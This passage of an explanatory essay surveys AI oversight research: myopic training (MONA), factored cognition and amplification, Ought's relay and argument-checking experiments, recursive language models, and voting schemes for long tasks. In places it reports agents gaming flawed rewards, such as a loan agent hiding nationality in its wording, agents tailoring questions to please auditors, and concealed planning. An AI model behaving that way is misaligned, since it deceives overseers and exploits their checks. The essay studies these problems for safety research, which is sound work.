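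In Byrnes's next example, the lidar system says it is unsure how to calculate the legal limit for a certain kind of laser pulse, and proposes buying the official safety standard for $225. The auditor can judge whether a typical engineer would be unsure, but not whether the agent is. The agent may already know the answer and have proposed the purchase because auditors like caution. Training would therefore favour questions that seem useful to an auditor over those that would resolve the agent's confusion.

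A single $225 purchase is easy to approve either way. The loss comes from hundreds of such decisions, each slightly off target, and only when the agent has to leave isolation to get information. While it thinks, it can look up anything in its saved copy of the internet, and training rewards it for finding what it needs because that improves the proposal. Longer isolated thinking therefore reduces this loss, but it also brings more of the hidden planning that worries Byrnes.

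The last example is the 37th move AlphaGo played in the second game of the match in which it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert players thought the move was a blunder and saw only later that it was brilliant. An auditor judging it in advance would have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, but they consider that limitation acceptable when nobody fully trusts the reward. The rules of Go define winning perfectly, so a move that wins is good even if nobody understands it. But when a task's score is flawed, an overseer can't tell whether an incomprehensible action that scores well is brilliant or exploits the flaw.

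They partly answer the general objection that such agents can't achieve much. Judging an action is often easier than thinking of it, so an agent can propose actions its overseer would have missed. They also prove that the trained agent earns at least as much reward as an expert if the approval correctly reflects how well that expert would do after each action. If the approval reflects the best possible continuation, the agent performs optimally. Neither result shows that a real overseer could judge an aeroplane design that accurately.

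In comments under Farquhar and colleagues' post, Rohin Shah, another of the developers, suggested two ways to reduce the loss of capability for an agent that uses a computer. The overseer could see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click, which would prevent many simple mistakes. Each step could also contain something like a hundred clicks, since approving clicks one at a time might leave the agent unable to do much. Shah expected an agent trained this way to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. If it opened the wrong page when booking a restaurant, for example, the overseer could see the history and approve going back.

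The experiments don't settle the argument. Optimizing over a short span made MONA agents do better than ordinary ones by the standard the researchers cared about. But the language-model tasks had only two steps each, and the overseer could see everything relevant, so neither tested a long project in which the agent knows much more than its auditor. Byrnes says a short span may not reduce the capability of current systems and may even increase it, and that his argument assumes future systems designed differently from today's language models. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think developers can still detect and fix most exploitation. They expect MONA to become more valuable as that gets harder.

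### Whether outcomes teach as efficiently as steps

Developers might also prefer to judge individual steps because this seems to give the learner more information, as it did in Lightman and colleagues' maths experiments.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this advantage is smaller than it looks. They consider a learner that has records of past jobs, each with only a total reward. The learner finds the step rewards that best fit those totals, then uses them to predict how well some new way of behaving, $\pi$, would do. With high probability, the error in that prediction is at most a constant times

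$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of recorded jobs, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures how well the records cover the situations and actions that $\pi$ would lead to.

Jia and colleagues show that learning from totals, like learning from step rewards, requires records of only the separate choices, not of whole sequences. Suppose a job has ten steps with four options at each, and the options in the recorded jobs were chosen at random. A given option at a given step appears in a quarter of the records, which makes $C$ equal to 4, but a given sequence of ten options appears in only one job out of 1,048,576. Learning from totals would therefore be impractical for long jobs if it required records of whole sequences.

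If many different first halves of a job lead to the same situation, and many different second halves follow from it, fitting the totals forces the learner's estimates for each half to be fairly stable. Overrating a first half and underrating a second half by the same amount can leave one total correct, but the errors can't cancel in every combination.

The equivalence holds only up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. By this bound, doubling the length of a job takes eight times as many records for the same accuracy, which could matter a great deal in practice. The result also assumes that the true reward is among those the learner considers. It is weakest for language models that treat all the text so far as the current situation. Once two sequences differ, they never share a situation again, so covering situations is as hard as covering whole sequences. Jia and colleagues acknowledge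 this when they discuss training language models token by token.

The theorem is about how much data a learner needs, and it assumes that the reward matches what people want. The safety argument for short training spans assumes instead that the reward has a flaw nobody has noticed. In the loan experiment, the score favoured decisions based on nationality. A learner that needed fewer examples to maximize that score would only have learned to exploit nationality sooner.

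Jia and colleagues also prove in the same paper that developers can reward each step by its advantage, which is how much better the job is likely to turn out after that step than after the choice a given policy would usually make. They show that the best behaviour by these step rewards is also the best by the final outcome. Developers who trust the outcome measure can therefore get step rewards efficiently and without human labels, but any flaw in that measure will affect the reward for every step. Farquhar and colleagues computed a closely related quantity when they used a frozen model's loan decisions to reward each summary, and the agent went back to hiding nationality in its tone.

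## What happened when people and models split problems into small parts

The auditor in Byrnes's aeroplane example has to judge a question about steel bolts without having followed the design. In factored cognition, everyone who works on a problem is in roughly that position. Each worker sees a small part of the problem and works on it briefly. The hope is that enough workers together can solve a problem that none could solve alone.

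The procedure is recursive. A worker who receives a question $Q$ either answers it directly or writes subquestions $Q_1$ to $Q_k$. Other workers answer those in the same way, splitting them again where they need to, and the first worker combines the results:

$$\text{Answer}(Q) = \text{Combine}\big(Q,\ \text{Answer}(Q_1),\ \dots,\ \text{Answer}(Q_k)\big)$$

Suppose the question is whether it is safe to delete the old customer tables. The first worker might ask whether every record has reached the new database, whether anyone has restored the backup, and which programs still read the old tables. The worker who gets the last question might ask for a list of programs that connected in the past three months, then ask about each one separately. The workers at the bottom don't need to know that a migration is under way. But if the first worker doesn't think to ask which programs use the tables,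 nobody further down will mention that the billing department's software still reads them, however carefully they work.

### Training a model to imitate a team

A team of people organised this way would be far too expensive for everyday use. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed training a model to give the answers such a team would give. They had in mind tasks whose results people can't judge unaided, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, where the outcome takes a decade to appear.

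Their method, iterated amplification, starts with a person and an untrained model. Three processes then run side by side:

- The person receives a question, writes subquestions for copies of the model to answer, and combines the answers.
- A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so that it can stand in for the person most of the time.
- The main model learns to predict the team's final answers from the questions alone.

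At first the model's answers are useless, so the person can answer only easy questions, and the model learns to copy those answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones, and the model learns to answer these too. With three subquestions per question, ten rounds would approximate a team with $3^{10}$, or 59,049, workers in its bottom row, though nobody assembles that team. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the term "imitative amplification" for versions like this one, in which the model learns by imitating the team.

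Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks. One of them resembles the chain of merged customer accounts. The model receives a table that shows where each of up to 64 items moves, and has to work out where an item ends up after as many as 63 moves. To find item $x$ after 13 moves, the team asks where it is after six, asks where six more moves lead from there, and looks up the last move:

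$$\sigma^{13}(x) = \sigma\big(\sigma^{6}(\sigma^{6}(x))\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ stands for one move. A model that can handle six moves can therefore help to produce training answers for 13.

The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers, though each training question took about twice as much computation. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program did the splitting instead of a person, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment gives no evidence about whether people can split up real problems.

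Weak workers can produce a strong whole only if a team of copies of the model, coordinated by a person, does better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something better than itself to learn from. The model also has to keep enough of that gain when it learns to imitate the team. In the experiments, it was always somewhat less accurate than the team. Suppose, for illustration, that a single number could measure performance. If each round of teamwork adds 10% and each round of imitation loses 5%, the model improves by 4.5% a round and doubles its performance in 16 rounds. If imitation loses 10%, the model gets slightly worse every round. The training questions also have to cover the subquestions that the team will ask, or the copies will face questions they weren't trained on.

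The finished model learns only to get from questions to answers, not to reproduce the team's steps. Christiano and colleagues expect it to find shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. They regard this as an advantage, because solving the parts separately can be much less efficient. But the small, readable steps then exist only while developers produce the training data, so a reviewer of the finished model may get an answer with no steps.

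### Ten minutes each

Ought, the group behind Elicit, tested whether people could split problems into small parts. In its first large experiment, from September to November 2018, programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need mathematical insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes, then handed over a shared document and the code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. Ought didn't require players to use a tree of questions and answers, because it wanted to see what strategies they would come up with by themselves (Ought, 2018). Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four.

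That result looks worse than it is. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen of the problems had no more than five players, so those problems got at most 50 minutes each. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relay with solo work, and they conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient than working alone.

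The longest chain is stronger evidence of a problem with short turns. Its 41 players spent nearly seven hours in total on one puzzle and made substantial progress, but a single line of code mishandled the first digit of each number, and the mistake was still there when the chain reached the last player. A player would have had to understand both the puzzle and the program within ten minutes to find it.

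One player remembers sometimes opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. The player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. The time spent catching up corresponds to the fixed term $a$ in the review model, applied to doing the work instead of checking it. If catching up takes eight minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for new work, so an hour of new work takes 30 turns, or five hours. With half-hour turns, the same work takes less than an hour and a half.

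Players found some ways to reduce that overhead. They labelled their notes to show which parts the next person could skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document and writing out next steps. Goldhaber and Evans think players might improve with practice, but the experiment ended before anyone could find out.

### Judging a film review from fragments

Ought's next published experiment did use a tree, but it asked people to check arguments instead of solving problems. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and write a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert picked quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the argument,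 with at most 200 characters of quotations on each side, and estimated how likely the step was to hold. At least four judges assessed each step. The procedure accepted a claim only if every step passed.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim with quotations for and against it | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
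| Subclaims, each with its own quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

The fragments clearly helped people who had no other information, but the extra level of subclaims made no clear difference. These figures overstate how well the procedure worked, because Ought chose the passing mark for each row after seeing the data, aiming to keep false claims out. With a different passing mark, the procedure accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones out of 49. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps. Ought had no group of judges who read the whole review, so the experiment can't show how much the splitting reduced accuracy.

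Ought's analysis of the mistakes is more useful than the scores. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. It was supported by quotations in which Ebert called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". He meant immature adults, which was clear from other parts of the review, such as a mention that one of them was a college graduate. In some cases like this, a 300-character quotation would have corrected the impression, but in others the evidence was spread across a review of about 5,000 characters and no short extract could convey it.

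True claims failed for a similar reason. Ebert might show that he admired a film through a paragraph of sympathetic description without saying so. Each sentence looks neutral, so an expert can't build a convincing case from a few of them. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases. It also found that many steps, despite holding too little context, were still too complex for the judges, who overlooked gaps in the evidence.

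### Novels and scientific papers

By 2021, language models could replace the human workers. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels, although it could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries (the first group usually had 10 to 13), and continued until one summary covered the whole book. Three levels of summaries were enough for books of hundreds of thousands of words.

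A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense by itself, so the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit in its small context. This helped more than giving it the earlier text, which took up too much space.

Labellers gave feedback on one summary at a time, at every level of the tree. They wrote an example summary or chose the better of two, working from the same passage or lower-level summaries that the model had seen. No reward passed from one summary to another, so the training span was a single summary. The labellers never had to read the whole book, which would have made each piece of feedback over 50 times as expensive.

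The model's summaries matched the quality of human ones for about 5% of books. They generally included important events, but often left out important details or missed the broader context. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, from a version of the model trained only on examples, introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer and never explains her connection to Obama. She was presumably relevant in the passage she came from, but the summary dropped the reason. With access to the tree, a reader could trace her back to that passage. Wu and colleagues list such tracing as an advantage of their method.

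*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a method Ought developed for repairing programs that split questions about scientific papers into steps, which it used in its work on Elicit. A simple program to describe the placebo in a medical trial first finds the relevant section of the paper and then extracts the description. When the answer is wrong, the developer checks the input and output of each call to the model to see whether the program found the wrong section or misread the right one. The developer then changes only the step that failed, perhaps by first listing the experiments in the paper and asking about each one, and tests the program again to find the next failure.

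| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the placebo in a trial | 25% | 65% |
| Assessing whether participants kept to their treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answering questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These figures come from papers that the developers had set aside for testing. Inspecting the steps clearly worked for debugging, but the developers always had the correct answers to compare with, and an overseer of a truly difficult task would not have them. The gains are also weak evidence about whether small steps make a model reason better, since Reppert and colleagues attribute most of the gains to better use of long texts.

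Even a model that gets all the parts right may combine them badly. In work by Press and colleagues, cited by Reppert and colleagues, a model that had answered every subquestion of a question correctly still got the full question wrong about 40% of the time. A mistake in one part can also spoil every answer that depends on it. When the research group EleutherAI had early language models evaluate nested expressions, the models made more mistakes as the nesting got deeper.

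### What longer contexts changed

GPT-5, released in 2025, can take in 272,000 tokens, about 133 times as many as the model Wu and colleagues used. Some models now accept a million. Many novels and almost all scientific papers fit in a single input, so developers seldom have to split them to get them into the model. This removes the original reason for much of the work on summaries and papers.

A model may not be able to use all of a text, even when the text fits in its context. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, found that GPT-5 gets worse as inputs grow, and does so sooner when the answer depends on many parts of the text. They built a scaffold that stores the text outside the model and at first shows it only basic information, such as the text's length and opening. The model writes code to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to other models, in loops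 if necessary. Those models can sometimes split their pieces again. The table gives GPT-5's scores out of 100 in four versions of the test. The smaller GPT-5-mini handled the pieces.

| Task and length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Scaffold, no helpers | One level of helpers | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about computer code (23,000 to 4.2 million) | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
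| Research questions over 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Labelling and counting entries (131,000) | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Finding pairs of related entries (32,000) | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from keeping the text outside the model and searching it with code. Helpers mattered more on the other two, where the answer depends on nearly every entry or pair of entries. The pairs task fits into GPT-5's context eight times over, yet GPT-5 alone scored almost nothing. One level of helpers raised the average cost from 16 to 33 cents per question. So recursive splitting is useful again, but now because the model can't give every part of the text enough attention in one pass, even when the text fits.

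The person's role has also changed. In the book project, a fixed program divided the text, and Ought's developers designed each step of their programs. In this scaffold, the model divides the work itself, and it can do so badly. With one level of helpers, the open model Qwen3-Coder improved from 36 to 48 on the counting task, but with two levels it fell to 26. It often wrote faulty code, and letting the helpers write code too spread the problem.

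GPT-5.2's score on a test of long reasoning problems depended heavily on how the problems were split. It solved 38.7% of the problems alone, 50.6% with the recursive scaffold, and 65.6% when Zhang and colleagues added hints on how to divide them. On the maths problems, the scaffold lowered its score from 26.0% to 5.6% without hints, but raised it to 32.0% with them.

Recursive systems can be hard to follow from their main context alone. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a design in which the model opens a separate context for a subproblem, solves it there and returns only the answer. The complete record still contains the working, but the context that receives the answer does not. An engineer who reads only the main context would see the conclusion that the old tables are safe to delete, but not the reasoning behind it.

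### Whether understanding can be divided

Some critics think important problems need one mind to hold all the relevant ideas at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this argument to Christiano in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagines workers who start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop work for good after that day. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. No everyday comparison can explain it well enough for someone who doesn't know calculus to design anything with it.

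In one sense they could, because *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that any computable problem has a recursive decomposition, and that each part can need exponentially less context than solving the problem in a single context would. Yudkowsky already accepts that workers could carry out the steps of a program they don't understand. He worries that well-meaning workers can't steer a project toward good ends if none of them understands what it is doing. He compares them to the person in John Searle's Chinese room, who produces Chinese sentences by following rules, without knowing what the sentences mean, and so can't use the room to order the food they like.

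Christiano replied that he wanted to start with workers that aren't pursuing anything harmful and combine them in a way that doesn't introduce a harmful search. He wasn't assuming that good parts make a good whole. He agreed that well-meaning workers could still carry out such a search together, and that amplification would then fail. He hoped to settle the disagreement by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and running the experiment.

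The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that ordinary companies had already tested splitting problems among people. A business owner who knows the law will usually write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer who have to explain things to each other. A designer who can program will usually build a better product than a designer and an engineer. Companies could make a great deal of money by closing these gaps, but they still haven't found a general way to do it. Wentworth also worries that in a very large tree of workers, someone near the bottom might ignore the question and write a stirring message about something the person at the top urgently needs to know. If each worker who reads the message finds it persuasive, it will rise through the tree whether or not it is true.

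One reply is that copies of a single model would avoid much of what goes wrong in companies. They wouldn't compete for credit or promotion, and once they had worked out a good way to cooperate, every copy could use it. Wentworth answers that he has worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing but still had plenty of trouble coordinating. The relay supports him, because its players had no obvious reason to work against each other and still lost much of their time to catching up.

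Another reply is to give each worker more to do. Rohin Shah, one of MONA's developers, predicted before the relay began that ten minutes would be too short for hard problems because explaining the work so far would take so long. He has since said that he would have been much more optimistic about half-hour turns. The evidence largely supports this. Relay players ran out of time before they understood the code, 200 characters were too few to correct a misleading quotation, and GPT-3 had to work from summaries because its context was small. But larger steps lose some of the benefits that small steps were meant to provide. Workers do more between checkpoints and have more room for the hidden planning that worries Byrnes. Larger steps also make it harder to collect training examples from people, which is why, according to Yudkowsky, Christiano's simulated workers had only a day.

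Workers can also pass context on in writing. This helped in the book summaries, and a clear note about the next job helped relay players. It works when the writer knows what the reader will need. Nobody in the 41-player chain could write a note about the faulty line, because nobody knew it was faulty. When a scaffold sent Claude's subquestions to separate contexts, accuracy fell partly because the model had left out something the reader needed. An engineer discussing Wentworth's argument described teams of ten who constantly explained things to each other until their knowledge overlapped. The engineer thought the project would collapse if a hundred people with a tenth of the time each replaced them.

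Poor training might explain some of the early failures too. There is now good evidence of this for models. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model splitting up unrelated tasks, and its scores on their four main tasks rose by a median of 28%. The question is still open for people, since most relay players worked on only a few problems. Practice might have taught them to write better notes and choose better subtasks, but it could not have supplied the parts of a film review that a 200-character quotation left out.

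None of these experiments required the workers to come up with an idea that was beyond each of them individually, as in Yudkowsky's example. The 10,000 agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof don't settle this either, because they were copies of a very capable mathematician. They were much closer to the larger workers Shah wanted than to people who learn algebra in a day.

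## How finer division changes reliability and cost

Suppose the migration agent gets each command right 99% of the time, and a single wrong command ruins the job. It will get three hundred commands right in a row only about 5% of the time. In general, if each step succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $s$ steps all succeed is

$$p^s$$

Small changes in $p$ make a large difference. At 99.9% per command, the chance of finishing the migration rises from 5% to 74%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps, $H$, that a model has an even chance of completing:

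$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent and any error ruins the job, a model that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step job. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step job. A benchmark that scores single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, although the model could now finish jobs ten times as long.

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, that one failure doesn't affect the next, and that nothing corrects a mistake later. Real work often violates all three assumptions. For example, an agent whose command fails usually sees an error message and tries again.

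The formula doesn't include the size of the steps. If a company splits the three hundred commands into three hundred separate calls to the model, the chance of success is still $0.99^{300}$. Finer division helps only if it makes each piece of work more accurate or makes it possible to catch errors along the way. It does harm if information necessary for a piece of work is lost in the split.

### Long jobs made of easy steps

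Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the open models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But when answering without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 with no mistakes.

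Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the job went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When they corrected every earlier answer, the models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone accounted for part of the drop. The more wrong answers they planted in the record, the further accuracy fell. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason at length did not. These reasoning models could also do many more additions in a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 did over 2,100, while DeepSeek-V3 failed at four when it wrote no reasoning. These figures come from an arithmetic exercise and older models, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

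The planted errors suggest one way that division can raise $p$. A model working in one long context sees its own mistakes and may make more as a result. If the scaffold starts each step in a fresh context, the model sees only the earlier mistakes that the scaffold passes on.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, combined fresh contexts with voting. Their system, MAKER, gives each small piece of a job to several separate calls of the same model and accepts the first answer to lead every other by $k$ votes.

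Their analysis shows how the cost depends on the size of the pieces. Let $m$ be the number of steps in each piece and $c$ the cost of generating one step. They assume that the right answer competes with a single rival, which gets one step wrong and the rest right. A call produces the right answer with probability $p^m$ and the rival with probability $(1-p)p^{m-1}$. The right answer is therefore $p/(1-p)$ times as likely as the rival, whatever the size of the piece. Its lead rises and falls like a gambler's winnings, and it gets $k$ votes ahead before the rival does with probability

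$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The two probabilities add up to $p^{m-1}$. All other calls go wrong in some other way and contribute no useful vote, so each useful vote costs $cm/p^{m-1}$. On average, a useful vote moves the right answer ahead by $2p-1$, which means that a lead of $k$ takes about $k/(2p-1)$ useful votes. The job has $s/m$ pieces, so the total cost is about

$$\frac{s}{m}\cdot\frac{cm}{p^{m-1}}\cdot\frac{k}{2p-1} \;=\; \frac{c\,s\,k}{p^{m-1}(2p-1)}$$

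Piece size cancels out everywhere except in the exponent. The table shows the cost of voting as a multiple of the cost with one step per piece, assuming $k$ stays the same.

| Steps in each piece | Cost multiple at 99% per step | Cost multiple at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 500 | about 150 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | 2.7 |

Long pieces are expensive because few calls complete them without a mistake. At 99% accuracy per step, only about one call in 150 gets 500 steps right. The cost doubles every time the piece grows by $H$ steps, the length at which the model has a 50% chance of making no mistakes. A more accurate model has a larger $H$, so it can handle much longer pieces before voting becomes expensive.

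Voting takes little compute when each piece is a single step. Suppose the migration agent is right 99% of the time and the scaffold requires a two-vote lead on each command. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all three hundred commands right rises from 5% to 97%, with about twice as many model calls. Longer jobs need only slightly larger leads. A four-vote lead is enough for a 95% chance of completing a million steps at the same accuracy per step.

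Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each call gave the model a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned one move and the new position. The required lead was three votes.

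MAKER made every move correctly. Almost all moves needed only a few votes, though one took 18 rounds. In an earlier trial, Meyerson and colleagues had run the model twice on the same 10,000 positions, and it got no position wrong both times. They also discarded badly formatted answers and any longer than 750 tokens, because answers over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

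The run shows that a system can carry out a known procedure over a very long job. It doesn't measure how well a model can solve problems, since a short program could produce the same moves. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined each step in advance as one move. For most work, someone has to find the right division first. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model that divides a task itself may skip necessary parts or add irrelevant ones. Meyerson and colleagues have tried using votes across model calls to choose the division also, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

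The puzzle also suits tiny steps unusually well. The position of the disks is the only record of earlier work that the next call needs, and the scaffold can count votes because the strategy allows only one right move. By contrast, two different migration scripts could both work, but a scaffold that looked for identical text would count them as disagreeing.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that tiny steps are also safer, because each call is given little information about the world, has a narrow purpose and can run on a small model. They expect this to make auditing easier. But a million steps are too many for a person to read, so most of the auditing would have to be automatic.

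### Steps that fail every time

Voting works only if different calls make different mistakes. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) studies Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which different calls often make the same mistake. It starts with a row of red pieces and an equal row of blue pieces, separated by an empty square. The pieces slide or jump forwards until the two colours have swapped places, which takes 255 moves with 15 pieces of each colour. As in the Hanoi experiment, the model received the strategy and had to produce both the move and the resulting position without tools.

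The models got most moves right almost every time but failed on a few of them more often than not. When they failed, they had usually chosen the right move but copied the board wrongly. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to drop a piece from a long run of identical red ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one.

More votes make such a step less reliable. If a call is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, then by the formula above the right answer has a 23% chance of winning when a three-vote lead is required, and a 2% chance when a ten-vote lead is required. If the vote picks the wrong board, the next call can't detect that a piece has disappeared, because it has no record of the earlier position.

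Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, a system called LEAD, looks a few moves ahead. It first gets the next move from many separate model calls and accepts it if all the answers match. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. The system discards any sequence that contradicts moves it has already made. It then counts each remaining sequence as a vote on the disputed move, and repeats this until one answer is three votes ahead.

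| Model | Pieces of each colour | Isolated moves | Isolated moves with voting | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The figures show how often each method solved the whole puzzle. GPT-5.2's results with voting don't fit the simple formula $p^s$, under which longer jobs should always be harder. The model never solved the puzzle with 15 pieces of each colour, but it solved the one with 16 in 96% of runs, even though that takes 33 more moves. Success depended on whether the puzzle contained a move that the model consistently got wrong. Looking ahead could be wasteful where voting was enough, and it did worse than voting for Qwen3-235B with 14 pieces.

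Looking ahead also uses more tokens. With 13 pieces of each colour, o4-mini used about 460,000 tokens per attempt with isolated moves, 1.5 million with voting and 7 million with LEAD.

A larger step can make a hard move easier. In the puzzle with 15 pieces, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when it started from the position just before that move. It got the move right 74% of the time when it started one move earlier and wrote out both moves, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Pushkin and Abbé also ran tests with no limit on how many moves a model could make before the scaffold restarted it from the position it had reached. Isolated moves were generally more reliable, but GPT-5.2 did better with the longer stretches on the harder puzzles. Pushkin and Abbé think the restarts let it begin from easy positions and continue correctly through the hard ones.

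Other remedies might work without larger steps. The hard moves mostly differed between models, so votes from a mixture of models might avoid the shared mistakes. Pushkin and Abbé also suggest numbering the pieces so that the model no longer has to copy long runs of identical symbols, but they haven't tested this. Where tools are allowed, a program could update the board instead.

### Teams of agents on open-ended work

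Unlike puzzles, most work lacks exact rules and a complete record of its current state. Researchers have mainly studied dividing such work by comparing one agent with a team. These comparisons change more than the size of the steps, because a team also splits the context and has to spend effort on communication.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or did both. The researchers used the same prompts and tools throughout and tried to match the amount of computation.

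| Task | Success rate of one agent | Relative change with teams |
|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in a version of Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so an 81% increase in financial research means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Averaged across all tasks, teams performed almost the same as the single agent.

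Dividing the work among agents helped most in financial research, where no agent had to wait for the others. One could study news and regulation, another could read company filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations, before a coordinator combined their findings. Division worked worst for crafting objects in Minecraft. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third did the only necessary work.

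Teams with a coordinator took 27.7 turns on average, versus 7.2 for a single agent, and achieved about a third as many successes per token. Teams that had both a coordinator and direct discussion took 44.3 turns and did slightly worse. But the extra communication reduced errors in which an agent overlooked something already established. The rate of these errors fell to 8.3% with a coordinator, from a baseline of about 16–25%, and stayed at 24.1% when the agents worked separately.

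Kim and colleagues also estimated that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of tasks. This is a rough rule. Average results on the office and command-line tasks don't fit it neatly, and the statistical evidence for it weakens once the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same set of tasks.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, explain why a team can be at a disadvantage even with equal computation. Write $Y$ for the right answer, $C$ for everything a single agent can see, and $M$ for the messages that a team writes from $C$. Then

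$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent with the full context could always write the same messages itself and then reason from them, so it can do at least as well as an agent that sees only the messages.

This assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. If it overlooks part of a long text, a well-designed team may find what it missed, as helpers may have done for GPT-5 on the task of finding pairs of related entries. The inequality also doesn't cover agents that collect new information while they work, as the agents in the financial research did.

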